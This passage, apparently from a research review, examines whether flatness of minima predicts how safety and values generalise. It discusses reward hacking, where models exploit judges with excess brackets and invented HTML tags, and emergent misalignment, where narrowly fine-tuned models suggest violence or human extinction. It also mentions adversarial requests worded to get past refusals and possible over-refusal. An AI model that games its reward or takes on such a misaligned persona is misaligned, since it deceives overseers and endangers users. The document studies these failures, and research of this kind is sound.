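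Peng and colleagues changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Removing it lowered Llama 2's VISAGE score only from 85 to 81, but an early version of Mistral fell from 74 to 21. The size of the drop was unpredictable, but the ranking carried over fairly well. Among the five models tested with and without the default prompt, the higher-scoring model kept its lead in eight of the ten possible pairs. One exception was an early version of Vicuna, which scored higher than its successor with the default prompt (82 against 77) but much lower without it (56 against 74).

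Llama 2 has a deep safety basin for ordinary harmful requests, but it complied with four of six adversarial requests that other researchers had worded to get past its refusals. Small random changes to its weights often made it refuse them. The model's behaviour can therefore be erratic on adversarial requests even within a basin where it is stable on ordinary ones, and testing only ordinary requests wouldn't reveal this.

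Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical link between changes to the weights and changes to the input. A model's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so a small change to the input can have the same effect as a small change to that matrix. If the model tolerates all such changes to the matrix, it also tolerates the matching changes to the input. But the argument covers only tiny edits, such as replacing a word with a nearly identical token, whereas moving from a chat to an office assistant with email access changes almost the whole input. Chen and colleagues also infer from the theory, without testing it, that larger models should resist adversarial wording better because their basins are wider.

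Yang, Tao and colleagues come nearest to a direct test, though they looked at curvature and not at basin width. They trained models on one set of safety preferences and tested them on four other collections of harmful requests. They compared ordinary DPO with versions that used SAM's uphill step to seek flatter solutions, either for all the weights or only for those most relevant to safety. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, according to two automated judges:

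| Training method | Familiar data, judge 1 | Familiar data, judge 2 | New collections, judge 1 | New collections, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| DPO, flatter in all weights | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| DPO, flatter in safety-related weights | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Seeking flatness lowered the rate on the new collections by about 2 to 3 points. When the researchers applied it only to safety-related weights, the improvement was larger on new data than on familiar data, as P3 would predict. But replacing DPO with a version designed to tolerate mislabelled preferences lowered the average rate on the new collections far more, from 22.9% to 2.1%, and adding the search for flatness lowered it further, to 1.4%.

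The new collections also consist of requests a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A better test would include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and situations where the model has to act instead of reply.

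## Flatness in reward models and preference training

Most attempts to use flatness in preference training are aimed at reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. Papers on the subject use "sharpness" for at least three quantities. (A "policy" here is the model that reinforcement learning updates.)

- **Loss sharpness** is how much a training loss rises when the weights change. Both a reward model and a chatbot trained with DPO have one.
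- **Reward sharpness** is how much a reward model's score falls when the answer or picture it is scoring changes slightly.
- **Policy sharpness** is how much the average reward falls when the policy's weights change.

Reward sharpness is the measure most likely to be relevant to preferences outside the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any that people compared, so the reward model has to score unfamiliar inputs. Low loss sharpness supports only P1, which concerns new data of the same kind as the training data. Low policy sharpness mainly concerns persistence, because it involves changing the weights while keeping the prompts the same.

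Even reward sharpness describes only small changes to the input. Suppose we can place every possible answer along a line, and the reward model's score has three peaks:

| Peak | Score at the peak | Lowest score within 0.1 of it |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Answers with odd formatting | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Answers that are far too long | 1.2 | 1.19 |

A policy that maximizes the score will produce oddly formatted answers. A policy that maximizes the lowest score among nearby answers will produce overlong ones, which are still wrong. Flattening removes the narrow error in scoring formatting but leaves the wide error in scoring length. The bias toward long answers in Wang and colleagues' reward model was probably also a wide error, since one extra sentence is unlikely to change a score much.

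### Reward sharpness in image generators

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture make a classifier mislabel it. They define reward sharpness as:

average over images of [r(x) − lowest r(x + ε) with ‖ε‖ < ρ]

Here r(x) is the score of image x, ε is a change to the image, and ρ is the maximum size of that change. The method estimates the lowest score by taking one step of length ρ in the direction in which the score falls fastest. For small ρ, this step lowers the score by roughly ρ times its slope.

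Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, to raise its score from the reward model HPSv2. During training they tracked reward sharpness and the scores from two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, which served as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

These correlations come from successive points in the training of one setup, so sharpness and quality may both have drifted with time. If sharpness rises steadily while quality falls steadily, the correlation is −1 whether or not one affects the other. The number of training steps would then predict quality just as well. A better test would compare several runs at the same step, or check whether quality fell most when sharpness rose most. Kim and Sim also report that the one-step estimate correlated better than estimates with more steps,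 so the published figures are for the version that did best.

Reward models can also be unreliable judges. If all three models overrate saturated colours, for example, a generator can exploit this without lowering the judges' scores. A judge might also give an image a low score only because it differs from the judge's training data. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the judges are useful only if their weaknesses differ from those of HPSv2.

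Their training method raises the lowest score nearby instead of the score itself. It perturbs both the image and the generator's weights, the latter in the same way as SAM. They added it to several existing fine-tuning methods, including AlignProp and DRTune. These are the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the test prompts released with HPSv2:

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
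| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.84 |
| DRTune, flattened | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.90 |

(For the last ImageReward score, one table in the paper has 1.45, but the text and another table have 0.90.)

AlignProp alone showed mild reward hacking, raising HPSv2.1 while lowering PickScore. With flattening, all three scores rose. But HPSv2.1, a version of the training reward, rose by seven points, so flattening may partly work by making training better at raising any reward. The gains for DRTune were small. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune with flattening reached a PickScore of 22.41, against 22.40 for the original model.

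Kim and Sim write that perturbing either the image or the weights alone helps, but with DRTune each lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83. They also ran a study with 17 human evaluators, which they consider too small to be conclusive and treat as supporting evidence. One of their two prompt sets, DrawBench, came from outside the training source, which is a mild shift. Neither set tests values in the sense of refusals or goals.

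### Reward hacking in language models

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect policy sharpness to reward sharpness in three steps. Penalizing the size of the gradient steers training towards flatter regions of weight space. In a flat region, similar answers should rarely get very different scores. And if the true reward changes smoothly from one answer to the next, a big jump in score between similar answers must be a mistake. They express the last step as a bound:

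extra loss of the reward model ≥ 2[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × P

P is the share of answer pairs in which the two answers are within a distance δ of each other but their scores differ by more than K. L is the fastest rate at which the true reward can change, and K must be larger than Lδ. If K is 2, Lδ is 0.5 and P is 10%, the reward model's loss is at least 0.013 higher than a perfect model's.

If P is zero, the bound only requires the extra loss to be at least zero, which is always true. So although sharp jumps mean a reward model must be wrong somewhere, a model can also be badly wrong without them.

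The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for text. "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Never take these tablets with alcohol" differ by one word, but the first is dangerous advice. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead, and acknowledge that their proof assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have.

To test the idea, they trained a policy with a billion weights to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model served as the ground truth, so they could measure the smaller reward model's error on the policy's latest summaries. They estimated the policy's sharpness as the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to its weights.

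Training penalized the policy for moving away from a reference model, which was periodically replaced with the current policy. After each replacement, the gradient's size jumped and then fell, and policy sharpness and the reward model's error fell with it. This pattern repeated several times, which makes it better evidence than a correlation over one steady drift. But each replacement restarted the process, so the three quantities could still move together without one causing another.

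Ackermann and colleagues then penalized the size of the gradient directly. In one set of experiments, a small language model judged answers to school maths problems, and the researchers checked the real accuracy separately. In another, a GPT-4.1 Nano judge compared replies to general instructions with reference replies:

| Penalty during training | Maths accuracy, 0.5-billion model | Maths accuracy, 1.5-billion model | Instruction win rate, 3-billion model |
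|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 44.2% |
| Distance from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Size of the gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% | 59.2% |

Without a penalty, the smaller maths model learned to get undeserved high scores from its judge by using excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and its gradient grew as this hacking began. A developer might therefore monitor gradient size to detect this kind of hacking.

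Monitoring the gradient could miss some failures. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour "flat but incorrect maxima", which could make the gradient misleading. They saw no such case, but their maths tests used new problems of the same kind as in training. In the instruction test, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the responses, so the win rate measures agreement with the same judge on new prompts.

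There is also no general reason to expect reward hacking to be fragile. In a discussion of *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a LessWrong commenter doubts that hacking is more "brittle" than other strategies when the weights change. Hacking differs from honest success in what people intended, and the reward function doesn't distinguish the two. The commenter suggests perturbing the weights around known hacking solutions and checking whether the reward falls faster there than elsewhere.

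Hong, Lee and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, offer another explanation for why reward models fail on unseen inputs. They attribute these failures mainly to wide variation in the length of the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes a score. If the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, multiplying them all by ten keeps the hidden state's direction the same but makes both its length and the score ten times as large. Variation in length could therefore make a reward model look sharp. If so, sharpness would be a symptom, and controlling the lengths would be a more direct remedy than reducing sharpness.

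### Sharpness-aware preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to hack, but it sometimes makes both preferred and rejected answers less likely, when it is meant to make the preferred ones more likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies this "squeezing effect".

A model with three possible answers shows how it arises. Suppose the model's favourite answer has a probability of 70%, the preferred answer 20% and the rejected answer 10%. Consider only the part of DPO that pushes the rejected answer down. A gradient step lowers that answer's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the favourite gains most. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9:

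| Step | Favourite answer | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| After an ordinary step | 83.2% | 14.4% | 2.4% |
| After a SAM step, radius 0.5 | 81.5% | 15.7% | 2.8% |

The preferred answer's probability falls from 20% to 14.4%, although nothing lowered it directly. The other half of DPO raises that probability, but not always by enough to offset the drop.

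SAM reduces the effect because its uphill step first makes the rejected answer more likely, where the gradient is smaller. This does slightly more than shorten the step, since an ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.9 would also bring the rejected answer down to 2.8% but leave the preferred answer at 15.0%.

Luo and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. Their practical method, logits-SAM, also perturbs only the output layer, which has less than 5% of the weights in the models they checked. The method adds 2–3% to training time.

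In tests, logits-SAM improved DPO on dialogue, summarization and general instructions. A GPT-5-mini judge rated Pythia-2.8B's replies better than the human-preferred ones 60.5% of the time with logits-SAM and 56.4% without it. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 19.0% to 23.1%. But the method needs careful tuning. On summaries, a radius of 0.0001 raised the win rate against human-preferred ones from 34.8% to 36.6%, while a radius of 0.001 lowered it to 29.9%. The researchers tried three radii for logits-SAM but left DPO at its recommended settings, which gives logits-SAM a small advantage.

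One of their experiments measured a safety habit. They trained Gemma-2B-IT on preferences about harmful requests and counted how often it refused, with and without a technique called CHES that filters out the half of the training pairs most likely to cause squeezing:

| Training | Refusals, training requests | Refusals, test requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
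| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO with CHES | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO with CHES and logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

This comes closer to learned values than maths scores do. But the test requests came from the same benchmark as the training requests, so the result supports P1 more than P3. The researchers also didn't report refusals of harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from excessive caution. Filtering the data alone helped more than logits-SAM alone.

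Luo and colleagues measured flatness only for Mistral-7B, where Logits-SAM lowered the trace of the Hessian by 11%, from 13,370 to 11,860. We therefore don't know whether the Gemma model that refused more often was flatter, or whether its flatness would have predicted the increase in refusals.

### Flat reward and robust policies

The clearest experimental evidence that policy sharpness matters comes from simulated robots. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) added SAM to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained with PPO alone cut through a narrow gap between two obstacles, where a small error causes a crash. The agent trained with SAM added took a safer route around them.

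They then trained three simulated bodies to run or hop and changed the conditions afterwards. The table shows the average reward before and after each change:

| Body and change | PPO | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, noisy actions | 4,758 → 1,469 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| HalfCheetah, torso 20% heavier | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| Hopper, torso 20% heavier | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
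| Walker2d, torso 20% heavier | 4,957 → 782 | 5,205 → 5,284 |

SAM also made the policies much flatter, cutting the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 15,193 to 276 for HalfCheetah and from 7,240 to 272 for Walker2d. This is evidence that training for flatness can help when conditions change.

The theory is weaker than the title suggests. Lee and Yoon's proposition says that if reward stays constant for weight changes up to size E, the policy tolerates changes to its actions of size Δ, where Δ is at most about ‖J‖E and J describes how strongly the weights affect the actions. Because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't guarantee any tolerance. Suppose a robot has two joints, each controlled by one weight, and the same small change in weight moves the first joint 100 times as far as the second. Changing the weights then tests large movements of the first joint but only tiny ones of the second.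 A guarantee for both joints would have to use the second joint's smaller range, but the proposition's limit comes from the first. Ackermann and colleagues build on this proposition for their first link between weights and answers.

The changes also concern physics, and the goal stays the same throughout, so these tests measure competence and not values.

Another approach controls the size of the gradient through the training examples. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) modifies GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The modified version gives less weight to tokens the model is unsure about, because those tend to produce large gradients. It raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.42 to 0.63 on logic puzzles, and from 13.8%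 to 27.3% on questions that required searching for facts. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 40.6% to 43.0% on maths benchmarks.

Le and colleagues treat the size of the gradient as a measure of sharpness, but it measures slope, not curvature. The slope is zero at the bottom of both the wide and narrow valleys. Halving a loss also halves its gradient without moving its minima, so smaller gradients under the new weighting don't show that training found a flatter region. Some of the search questions came from datasets outside the training data, which tests a shift in subject matter, but none of the tests concerned values.

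*Flat-RLVR* uses SAM to address yet another kind of sharpness, the tendency of GRPO to concentrate a model's probability on a few ways of solving a problem. It measures the breadth of a model's solutions by Pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 attempts is correct. These are averages over five maths benchmarks:

| Model | First-attempt accuracy, GRPO | First-attempt accuracy, with SAM | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, with SAM |
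|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.6% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 18.2% | 59.4% | 61.4% |

The first of these models also became flatter. Random noise raised its loss by 0.06 on average with SAM, compared with 0.44 without it. But each result is an average of only three runs, and most of the gains in Pass@256 are within the margin of error. The method also centres the gradients and adjusts SAM's radius to the difficulty of each problem, so the improvements may not be due to SAM alone.

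*Flat-RLVR* reports only maths and coding scores. To apply its main measure to safety, a developer would need to count how often at least one of many replies is harmful, rather than correct. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 256 is 92%. Preserving rare answers helps when a program can pick out the correct one, but it could be dangerous when users can keep asking until they get a harmful one.

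Flatness can also refer to a policy's behaviour instead of its weights. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) seeks policies whose reward stays high when their answer probabilities change slightly. Rescaling the weights doesn't change those probabilities, so this definition avoids the problem behind P2. The method aims to keep abilities stable under later fine-tuning, so it concerns persistence.

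### Intervention and prediction

Several of these methods lower sharpness and improve results, but a developer still can't assume that the flatter of two models has better values. Suppose a model's score on a test of values is the quality of its training data minus its sharpness. A model with a data quality of 60 and a sharpness of 3 scores 57, while one with a data quality of 80 and a sharpness of 5 scores 75. Lowering either model's sharpness would raise its score, but the sharper model scores higher because its training data is better.

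Defenders of flatness can fairly reply that interventions are stronger causal evidence than correlations. Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparisons of finished networks mix the effects of sharpness with those of learning rates and data. When researchers train the same model on the same data with and without SAM, they can attribute the difference to SAM. On this view, Kim and Sim's improved images are stronger evidence than their correlation of −0.80, and weak correlations elsewhere don't show that flatness has no causal role.

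The reply is right about SAM, but SAM changes more than sharpness. In DPO, it changes how probability moves between answers at every step, which could help even if the final model were no flatter. In one of Kim and Sim's setups, flattening also kept the images much closer to the original model's, with a distance of 48.7 instead of 76.4 on a standard measure. Staying close to the original is itself a common defence against reward hacking. In another setup, flattening moved the images slightly further away, so closeness can't explain all the gains.

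Rescaling a model's weights is the closest thing to changing only its ordinary sharpness, and it doesn't change the model's values. A sharpness measure that is invariant to rescaling might still track something that affects them.

A more informative experiment would train many copies of a model from the same starting point, on the same data, in three groups. One group would use ordinary training, one would use SAM, and one would use SAM with its uphill step replaced by a random step of the same length, which does little to favor flatness. The researchers would tune the groups to reach the same training reward and the same distance from the original model. They would then test every copy on prompts where the intended values and a known proxy call for different answers.

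If SAM did no better than the random step, its apparent benefit would have come from something other than seeking flatness. If it did better, the next step would be to lower sharpness by the same amount in other ways, such as averaging weights, and compare the gains. If those gains were smaller, something about SAM other than the lower sharpness would probably be responsible.

Researchers would need a separate check to show that flatness predicts how well values generalize. Among copies trained with identical settings, the flatter ones would have to do better on the test of values. To compare different chatbots, researchers would also have to fix the flatness measure and its radius in advance, then see whether it correctly ranked models from different training recipes. None of the studies above does this. Lee and Yoon had a good opportunity, because they also tested RARL, a method that trains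 a policy against an adversary. When the torso was heavier, RARL's Walker2d policy lost only about 1% of its reward, while PPO's lost 84%. Lee and Yoon published flatness measurements for PPO with and without SAM, but not for RARL, so we can't tell whether flatness would have predicted the RARL policy's robustness too.

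## When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour more broadly than intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes suggested violence as a quick way to make money, or argued for wiping out humanity. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

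By the behavioural definition, emergent misalignment is a case of learned values generalizing, so a property of the minimum that helped every learned behaviour generalize would make it worse. Developers need to predict which behaviours will spread and how far. Researchers have looked for predictors in the training loss, the optimizer, the direction in which the weights move and the training data.

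### Measuring the spread

Reported rates of misalignment depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy. They leave out items from the fine-tuning domain and express each increase in a behaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible. A rise from 20% to 60% is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the shift is 0.5.

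They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the adapters left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched. Pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions often differed in particular behaviours, and the largest difference within a pair was typically 0.28. The eight-question rate explained only 28% of the variation in deception, so a measure of flatness could predict that rate perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether a model had become deceptive.

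Findings also differ on whether emergent misalignment increases with model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Jason, a researcher who described a study of optimizers on LessWrong in July 2026, also found no clear relationship among models with more than a billion weights. The studies used different tests, which may explain some of the disagreement.

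### Training loss and learning schedules

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on narrow data, such as insecure code and bad medical advice, and compared their training loss with their alignment on unrelated questions. In most cases, the lower the training loss, the more broadly misaligned the model became.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* then looked for solutions that fit the narrow data equally well without the broad damage. It fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others cycled it up and down. A sudden rise in the learning rate can move the weights from one minimum to another, so this was a reasonable way to search for other solutions. The paper's conference abstract reports that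 none of the 29 schedules combined better broad alignment with similar or lower training loss.

The detailed results do include small exceptions. For each set of questions, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest such advantage on a 100-point scale. A positive correlation in the table means that runs with lower training loss were less aligned:

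| Test questions | Number of questions | Correlation between loss and alignment | Largest advantage at lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 24 | 0.83 | 16.1 points |
| General user questions | 24 | 0.42 | 9.9 points |
| General user questions | 200 | 0.51 | 4.1 points |
| Harmfulness questions | 24 | 0.44 | 14.4 points |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 0.84 | 1.5 points |

The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows, as one would expect if it were mostly noise. The 29 runs form 406 pairs, and on a short test the largest of 406 noisy differences will look impressive by chance. The average alignment score on the general questions was only about 34, so no schedule came close to avoiding the problem.

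This is limited evidence about the loss landscape because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their presentation slides, the schedules may not have reached meaningfully different minima. If all 29 runs ended in the same valley, comparing them can't show whether another valley would have been better. The paper leaves measuring sharpness to future work.

A developer may do better by stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during 40 steps of training on insecure code. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had gained 93% of the coding skill by step 8, when its answers to unrelated prompts were still about as aligned as those of a copy trained on secure code. After that, its alignment fell sharply. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had 93% of the skill on average, but only 75% in one run.

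"Safe" here means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, so they could have missed a small amount of misalignment. The result still complicates any method that relies on the flatness of a minimum, because the model a developer would want to release hasn't reached a minimum.

### Optimizers and the shape of the update

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, matters as well as the loss. Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 with four optimizers, four datasets and two batch sizes. Misalignment rates differed seven-fold between optimizers, with Muon preserving alignment best and Lion damaging it most. Part of the difference arose because some optimizers reached a lower loss. But each optimizer also lost a different amount of alignment as the loss fell, so they still differed substantially when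 compared at the same loss.

Learning rate and batch size, by contrast, seemed to affect alignment only through the final loss. Researchers usually vary sharpness by changing these two settings, since high learning rates and small batches tend to lead to flatter minima. If flatness had a separate effect on broad alignment, runs with the same optimizer and final loss but different batch sizes should have differed in alignment.

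That counts against a separate role for flatness, but the study did not test this directly. The two batch sizes may have led to similar sharpness in a short fine-tuning run. The optimizers may also have reached minima of different sharpness, in which case flatness could still explain part of the seven-fold difference.

Jason proposes a different explanation, based on how each optimizer spreads its changes across directions in a low-rank adapter. The adapter's singular values give the size of the change along each of several perpendicular directions. Singular values of (10, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) describe changes of the same total size, but the first set puts the whole change in one direction, while the second spreads it evenly and so has a "flat spectrum". Adam and Lion concentrated their changes in a few directions, while Muon spread them almost evenly.

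The spectrum describes how the weights moved during training, so a flat spectrum doesn't mean the minimum is flat. An evenly spread change could end at a minimum with a curvature of 2 or of 200.

When the researchers added a penalty that favoured a flatter spectrum, models trained with Adam and Lion recovered much of their alignment with almost no increase in training loss. With Adam on insecure code, the misalignment disappeared. This is good evidence that a concentrated spectrum contributes to misalignment, but Lion still did much worse than Muon after the penalty. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not fit this pattern. Its spectrum was the most concentrated of all, and flattening it made alignment worse. The SGD runs also had far higher losses, so they are hard to compare with the rest.

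Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using adapters of different ranks. An adapter's rank limits how many directions it can use. At rank 1, 10.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When they trained all the weights instead, the rate was close to zero. Their explanation is that a small adapter has no room for a separate solution to the coding task, so training strengthens the model's existing general tendency towards bad behaviour.

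Training more weights didn't help with every dataset, though. Training all the weights on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. The adapter's rank also made little difference in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the model, where training on insecure code made at most about 2% of answers misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt also measured how much this general tendency affected the training loss after fine-tuning. This measure is more specific than sharpness because it tests one known bad tendency. It correctly ranked four datasets by how much broad misalignment they caused, but four datasets can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect ranking would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

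### Shared directions in weight space

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on different narrow, harmful datasets changes a model's weights in similar ways, with the updates largely lying in a shared set of directions. If so, a developer could watch for movement in those directions. The fine-tuned models were also linked by linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Models made by blending these weights were consistently harmful.

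Such a path doesn't always exist, even between networks that compute the same function. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a loss of zero, but halfway between them the output is about 3 instead of 1 and the loss is 2.05. Fine-tuned models start from the same weights and usually don't move far, which makes a low-loss path more likely. The path between the misaligned models also shows why P4 matters, because every model in a wide stretch of low loss can have bad values.

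Nadaf tested whether the shared directions arise because the original model's loss is almost completely flat along them, which would leave fine-tuning free to move that way. The test used eight shared directions extracted from the weight updates of three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If a direction were degenerate, the loss would rise like w⁴ or more slowly, where w is the distance moved along it. The loss rose like w², with a measured exponent of 2.001. The same method correctly gave 4.00 in a test case designed to be degenerate.

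The shared directions had about seven times the total curvature of a random set. This fits Springer and colleagues' proposal that a few sharply curved directions matter most for safety. But Nadaf measured a behavioural loss around the original model, so the result rules out a flat direction where fine-tuning starts without showing how flat the misaligned minimum is where it ends.

Similar evidence comes from inside the models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each version by contribution to misalignment, and three heads were in the top five in all three versions. In the finance version, replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%,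 while replacing random heads didn't reduce it. In the medical version, the rate fell less, from 38.9% to 22.9%, and the test used only nine prompts.

Those three datasets all consist of advice, as do the ones used to train the models in Nadaf's work on shared weight directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this common format explains much of the convergence. They looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one 32-billion-weight model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but for medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, so those directions were almost unrelated.

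Removing a direction found in a different fine-tuned version can make misalignment worse. The version trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code version's direction raised it to 15.3%. These are directions in activations, so the result doesn't refute the finding about shared weight updates. But a monitor built from advice datasets could easily miss a model trained on harmful code.

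### Predicting the spread from the data

Li and colleagues found a better predictor in the original model's activations. Before fine-tuning, they ran the model on the harmful dataset's prompts and averaged its activations. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt were from that average. The smaller the distance, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on that prompt. The correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. Distance also did not predict the effect of rewording a prompt.

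Zhang and colleagues obtained a compatible result with a different method. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers to different questions would be afterwards, and their predictions accounted for between 22% and 52% of the variation. Unlike sharpness, these methods give a separate prediction for each question before fine-tuning.

The format of the fine-tuning data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed the format, for example by turning medical advice into Python functions, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. The model's existing knowledge may matter too. In a synthetic test in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread further from tasks the aligned model had learned well than from tasks that were hard for it.

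### Is the effect robust?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, argue that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier studies suggest. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model broadly misaligned. Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed.

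The apparent recovery was largely an artefact of response length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the third round. Length therefore explains why the recovery looked so quick and permanent, but it doesn't explain the original misalignment, which they reproduced. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiments, answer length didn't track the rate of misalignment either.

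The objection is more damaging to attempts to detect misalignment from the training path. Earlier research linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn around step 200 of the first round, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. In later rounds the direction kept swinging back and forth, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.
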